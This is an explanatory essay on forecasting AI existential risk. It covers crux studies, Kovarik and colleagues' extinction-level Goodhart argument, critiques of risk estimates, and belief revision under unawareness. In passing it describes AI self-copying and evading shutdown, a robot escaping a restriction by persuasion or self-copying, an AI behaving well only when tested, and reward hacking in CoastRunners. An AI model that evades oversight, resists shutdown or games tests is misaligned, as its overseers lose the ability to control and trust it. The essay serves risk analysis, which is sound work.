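Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen (C) and the probability of an existential catastrophe (U) if it did.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's belief on average. Their published figures match a standard formula from information theory. It begins by measuring the uncertainty in a probability p:

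H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

H is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest when p is 0.5. The value of information is the current uncertainty about U minus the average uncertainty that would remain after learning whether C happened:

H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C)).

In one of the report's examples, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate for the catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty about the catastrophe is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she knew the 2030 result. Learning that result would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, whereas knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

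That is a good crux by the project's standards. For several of the questions, the table gives the median share of uncertainty that an answer would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
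| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. That is reasonable, because such people would presumably have learned something important, but the question is a poor crux because it doesn't identify what.

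The institute tried a related method between May 2022 and October 2023. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified Bayesian networks from forecasting questions, chosen for how much their answers would reveal about AI risk. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Its ultimate question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

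Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened that question to the public, together with the four most informative shorter-term indicators. People can also forecast the ultimate question twice for each indicator, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. This shows which events forecasters consider important. A high informativeness score doesn't mean they are right about the connection, because the score comes entirely from their own conditional probabilities.

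### Would the best crux close the gap?

A question can inform both camps without reducing their disagreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would narrow the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant. By this measure, the best question was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The typical pair for this question was a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

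| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between Yael and Blake is 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators make the finding, the gap will grow to about 30 points, because Yael will become more worried and Blake's view will hardly change. If they don't, it will shrink to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these results by a 22% chance of the finding, which lies between the pair's own forecasts of it. On average, the gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%.

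Even this depends on whose probability is right. A consistent forecaster can't expect evidence to move their own estimate up or down on average, because if they did, they would already have reason to change it. If Yael's 31.5% probability of the dangerous finding is right, the possible rise and fall cancel out and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, whereas at Blake's 15% it shrinks by 1.8 points. The expected gap shrinks only if the dangerous finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

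### Missing cruxes or different worldviews?

The project may have missed the best questions. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and some were poorly worded. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves. But the question on the list was about four published demonstrations of this, and the typical member of either camp would have learned nothing from the answer. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another thought too much depended on who judged them.

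Several cruxes together might also explain much more than one. If each of ten questions closed 5% of the remaining gap, all ten would close 40% of the original gap. The institute didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, so nobody knows how much the questions overlap.

However, a longer deadline might not help. One question on the list was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070. It was more than three times as informative for the concerned group as the best question for 2030, but almost uninformative for the sceptics. It would widen the typical gap by about 5%.

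The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics' expected movements would therefore have been small whatever the reason for the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar probabilities (90% and 88%) to AI surpassing human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities (30% and 40%) to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a large fall in wellbeing. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

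The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points affect how a person interprets almost any event. In 2023 the sceptics put the chance of AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. AI has since solved open problems that mathematicians had tried to solve for years. This may not meet the question's exact terms, but both groups had said that such a success would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

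There may also be disagreements that no forecasting question can settle. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An event in 2030 could settle a factual premise and might be evidence about a causal one, but it can't settle what counts as a catastrophe or how much risk is acceptable.

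The second explanation fits the results better, because the camps agree on much of what AI will eventually be able to do and differ mainly on how quickly disaster could follow. This judgement is tentative and concerns only 22 people, whom the institute chose for their disagreement. Evidence could still affect the gap, since how fast the world can change is partly a factual matter, and the pace of AI progress since 2023 should count against the assumption that the world changes slowly.

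Comparing complete models might reveal such assumptions better than a shared list of questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a forecaster take another person's decomposition, put in their own probabilities and see what follows. If a sceptic did this with a concerned participant's model and still got 20%, the sceptic would have to change a number or add a variable, such as the time society has to respond. An experiment could assign some pairs to exchange models and others to answer a shared list of questions, then compare how far each group's forecasts move.

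## How far can predictions about systems without precedent be formalised?

A sceptic who tries out a concerned forecaster's model learns what that forecaster believes, but may learn nothing about how AI will behave. Anyone can formalise their beliefs about AI, or about aliens landing on Earth, by listing some claims, giving each a credence, and checking that the credences obey the laws of probability. Formalising a system is much harder. It means writing down how the system works, so that the conclusions follow from that and not from the modeller's opinions.

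Nuclear engineers came close to formalising predictions about systems without precedent in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex machine. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method assumes engineers can identify the possible failures in advance. That is a poor assumption for AI systems because people use them for almost anything, their reasoning is opaque, and their mistakes can look like correct answers.

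Carlsmith's six premises formalise one person's beliefs. The AI Futures Model goes further by using equations to describe how AI speeds up research. But most of its parameters are guesses, and changing one assumption about the shape of a curve can shift its forecast by two decades.

### What a model of extinction would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need before it could be used to test an argument that AI will kill everyone. In their opening analogy, Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon, and she expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Neither knows enough mathematics to predict the flight.

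They can still test Bob's argument with a much simpler model, as long as it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion, and the journey time. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument, however accurate it is in other ways. Including all three features isn't always enough. If the model leaves out the Moon's diameter, Alice and Bob can't tell how far off course the rocket could be and still hit the Moon.

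Kovarik and colleagues then apply the same method to a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. The original Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction-level version holds that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The argument for it has four premises:

- People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
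- An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and environment. People might also resist, which would give the AI a reason to remove them first.
- Restrictions on a powerful enough AI will fail, because the world offers many ways round them.

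They illustrate the last premise with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot needs only one way around this restriction to work, and it could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers hadn't thought of.

Each premise depends on some feature of the world, and a model without that feature can't test the premise.

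| Premise | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are hard to specify | "Human" and "harm" are made up of simpler things | A game with one button for "help" and one for "harm" |
| Wrong goals lead to disruption | The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, an online meeting space full of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
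| Restrictions fail | At least one way round them, such as other people to influence or the ability to copy itself | A model of Earth built in Minecraft |

Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. The modeller must have tried to represent the real thing with some accuracy. Chess, for example, is a fair model of chess tournaments but a poor one of medieval war. For a rigorous proof, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a strategy for each goal the AI might have and prove that the strategy is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker.

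### Why such a model is hard to solve

Suppose an AI divides ten fields between factories and farms, and its only goal is to maximise factory output. It builds factories on all ten fields and everyone starves. This model takes one line to solve, but it hardly tests the argument, because the modeller has put farms and starvation in by hand, the AI can't take anything apart, and nobody tries to stop it.

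Each repair makes the model larger. The modeller could replace "farms" with soil, water and plants, and "people" with bodies that need food and minds that can object. But even a world of 100 parts, each with two possible states, has more than 10³⁰ arrangements. The real world has every feature in the table, but nobody can solve it. Kovarik and colleagues describe many other environments, real and imaginary, to show how the conditions differ, but none of those is solvable either.

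"Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" concludes that the risk of extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. Theorists can't solve a model rich enough to test the argument that AI would cause extinction. To test it by experiment, researchers might have to build increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the argument is right.

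Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They argue that each condition seems to add complexity, but they haven't proved that every adequate model is too complex. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice. Even a proof of the hypothesis wouldn't show how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster, or give the probability of one by 2070.

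Experts may also be able to solve more than they could in 2024, now that AI can solve important open problems in mathematics. Better mathematics would help people solve a complicated model, but not judge whether it resembles the world.

Researchers can still experiment by putting an AI into a simulated world that is too complicated to solve and watching what it does. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI learned to score by going in circles, which its designers hadn't foreseen. Researchers can also study parts of the argument separately, such as whether an AI with a wrong goal tries to get round restrictions. Toy models can therefore support or weaken a premise, but they don't test the whole argument.

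### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024 and reissued in October 2026. By then such estimates had become mainstream news. That September the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford described the reaction when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

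Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, one of which is to use a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Proposed reference classes for extinction by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. None of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

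Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so they can estimate how often impacts much larger than any they have observed will occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of AI. Some estimate when AI will match humans by comparing it with the brain, but the assumptions behind that comparison have much less support, and it doesn't address loss of control.

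That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend with a good record on other questions. But people with good records disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Their written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models.

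The differences matter a great deal to a government doing a cost-benefit analysis. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk means 80 million deaths on average, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a democracy restricts people's freedom, for example by banning open releases of AI models, it owes them an explanation based on more than a guess.

### Can a track record reveal exaggerated risks?

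Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters who exaggerate rare risks can't be identified from their scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. The second forecaster is wrong only about the rarest 1% of events, and these errors barely affect their score. If the two answer different questions, it would take around a trillion questions to reliably identify the better forecaster by Brier score.

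The logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened, would need about 100 million. It also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that happens, so a forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% has a reason to report a probability towards the higher end.

If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and the number of questions needed would fall from a trillion to about 100,000. Testing only rare events would help even more. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events should expect about five of them to happen. If none does, their estimates are almost certainly too high. People can therefore detect exaggeration if they can find enough rare events of the right kind. However, skill at forecasting plane crashes or bank failures may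 not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, but that is a political principle and not evidence about the size of the risk.

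Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments treating an estimate of extinction risk as if it came from a validated method, but they don't object to forecasting in general. In the October 2026 preface to AI as Normal Technology, they call quantitative forecasts a good thing, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find estimates of extinction risk helpful.

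### Deciding without a number

A government that ignores these estimates still has to decide what to do, and as Telling the Future points out, every decision contains an implicit forecast. Declining to write the number down hides this forecast from critics, but the decision still depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves. They think restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions aren't needed if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but thought the policies should also work if the risk is high.

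This reply convincingly rebuts the idea that a government can stay neutral by ignoring the numbers, but it gives no reason to trust a particular figure. An official who rejects a published 10% must still make a judgement, but can reasonably ask for the argument behind the 10% before acting on it.

Another reader of the essay raised a difficulty that better data wouldn't solve. An estimate of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and a climate forecast can assume that nobody cuts emissions. AI forecasts have no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to make them better products. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk would be 20% if nobody responded to warnings and 2% if people responded well. One could publish 20% and the other 2% while disagreeing only about what the question meant. Anyone who formalises an AI risk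 should therefore state what response they assume.

### The possibilities nobody listed

Harford tells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about what form the computers would take, and much of the demand turned out to be for machines such as laptops and games consoles. Even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, the company could still have been caught unprepared.

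Unawareness means having no representation of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. A planner who gave laptops a 1% chance of taking over could raise that probability as sales grew, but one who had never thought of laptops would have no probability to update.

Forecasters usually reserve some probability for hypotheses they haven't thought of by adding a catch-all such as "something else" to their list. But they can't use evidence to work out how much to reserve, because evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis made it likely, and "something else" doesn't make any particular observation likely.

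For example, a forecaster might give a 9% chance to catastrophe by a known route, 1% to catastrophe by an unknown route, and 90% to no catastrophe. Five years then pass without any warning signs. The forecaster thinks this had a 30% chance of happening if a catastrophe by a known route is coming, and a 90% chance if none is coming. The odds of catastrophe by a known route against no catastrophe therefore fall from 1:10 to 1:30. How the 1% should change depends on whether catastrophes by unknown routes give warnings, which nobody knows.

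In some fields, people can estimate how often their lists of possible causes are incomplete. Car mechanics, for example, could count the breakdowns whose cause was missing from a fault tree. Forecasters can't do the same for AI catastrophes because there are no past ones to count.

### When a new possibility appears

Suppose a forecaster wants to explain why an AI passed a safety test. At first the forecaster considers two explanations, that the AI is safe (probability 0.6) or that the test was too easy (0.4). Then a colleague suggests that the AI recognised the test and behaved well because it was being tested. The forecaster had not thought of this and gives it a probability of 0.2.

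The other two probabilities now have to share the remaining 0.8. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old probabilities in the same ratio:

- The AI is safe: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- The test was too easy: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The ratio is 3 to 2 before and after. The rule makes sense if the new idea doesn't affect which of the old ones is more likely. It doesn't determine the new idea's probability, so the 0.2 is still a matter of judgement.

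Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't always require keeping the old probability ratios. In the example, if the test's designers overlooked the chance that an AI would recognise the test, they probably overlooked other things too. That should make "the test was too easy" more likely relative to "the AI is safe".

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the boundary between old and new beliefs blurs when awareness grows. The forecaster may have used "the AI is safe" to mean only that it behaves well, which could include an AI that behaves well only when someone is watching. In that case the new possibility was already part of the old one, and the whole 0.2 should come out of the 0.6. That would leave both old possibilities at 0.4 each and change their ratio from 3:2 to 1:1.

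Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that a person first revise the list of possibilities and only then assign probabilities to the new list. Here, the forecaster would have to settle what "safe" covers before deciding whether to keep the ratio. Schipper (2025) considers a person who isn't fully confident in their original probabilities. A new idea may lead that person to replace them with a set they had thought slightly less trustworthy, and the old ratios may no longer hold.

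Nobody has found a rule that works in every case, so a formal model can't fully specify how forecasters should react to a surprise. This is a problem for forecasts of AI, because researchers keep discovering new kinds of behaviour. A forecaster can at least record the old list, the new list and the reason for any change in the ratios.

### Does unawareness make comparison impossible?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws the much more radical conclusion that impartial altruists can't rank their strategies by expected value. Impartial altruists try to give equal weight to everyone their actions affect, however far in the future, and nobody has thought of many of those effects. DiGiovanni proposes judging each strategy by its "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which allows for such effects but is too imprecise to be a single number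 or to rank the strategies.

Suppose one AI safety programme has foreseeable benefits of 10 units and another has 4, and unforeseen effects could raise or lower each figure by up to 20 units. Either programme could then turn out better. Someone who assumed that the unforeseen effects cancel out on average would choose the first. DiGiovanni thinks nothing justifies that assumption. A later post, *Cluelessness*, restates the argument and sets out the lines of criticism that DiGiovanni considers most promising.

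The argument is hard to dismiss when applied to every consequence for the rest of time, but it has much less force against a forecast with a deadline. Whether AI fully automates a company's coding by the end of 2030 is a yes-or-no question, and an unforeseen event matters only if it changes the answer. Past forecasts over similar periods give some idea of how often that happens. It is also unclear how much a person must understand before they may compare two options, since people make sensible choices every day without foreseeing most of the consequences.

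### Predictions that time can test

People can reasonably trust a model that leaves things out if its predictions come true, but models of transformative AI are hard to test. There is too little past data to check Kwa's timeline model, so Kwa's note for METR suggests ways to measure its inputs instead. Researchers could examine records of how AI performs on real coding work, run controlled trials of how much it speeds people up, and list which tasks it takes over each year. These measurements would improve the model's input values, but only further years of automation can show whether the feedback loop works as the equations assume.

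Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if they came true. Survival would also provide little evidence about which forecast was better. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%, survival favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

Some tournaments avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It worked as well as ordinary scoring in tests on subjects such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI risk, where more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth. Now that the 2022 tournament's medians are public, future participants could also score well by repeating them.

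Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but the forecasters were human, so the study provides little evidence of how well AI can forecast. An ideal test would ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them.

Forecasts of milestones are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, but a milestone defined precisely enough to score may no longer measure what people care about. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Without that definition, Narayanan and Kapoor would have considered the forecast a reason to make the transition to AGI a global priority. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because doing well in exams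 doesn't show that an AI can do a job. They prefer forecasts of effects such as changes in employment or military spending on AI, although these are harder to define.

### Learning from smaller losses

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, tries to connect catastrophes with observable events. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of different sizes, from £1 billion or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

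Losses at the bottom of this scale may well occur within a few years, so the forecasters could build a track record. A forecaster who was badly wrong about these small losses would lose some credibility on the larger ones, but it is unclear whether being right about them should add much.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones should work for asteroids, because the same physics governs small and large impacts. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal doubts that this works for AI. There have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current systems, whereas people worry about future ones. titotal expects that such a trend would give a very low probability of extinction.

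The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's estimates of the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

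| Expert medians for the larger catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50. If AI disasters that killed ten times as many people were ten times as rare, the experts' 62% for the smaller event would imply less than a one in ten million chance of the larger one by 2050. They gave the larger one between 1% and 5%, depending on the pace of progress. They evidently expect such a catastrophe to come about in a different way from smaller accidents, such as through people losing control of AI. Forecasters could then learn little about it from data on accidents.

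Small losses can also change the risk of large ones. Some of LEAP's forecasters expect early disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of the population. If they are right, several serious accidents by 2035 could make a catastrophe by 2050 less likely, even though a trend fitted to the accidents would show the danger increasing.
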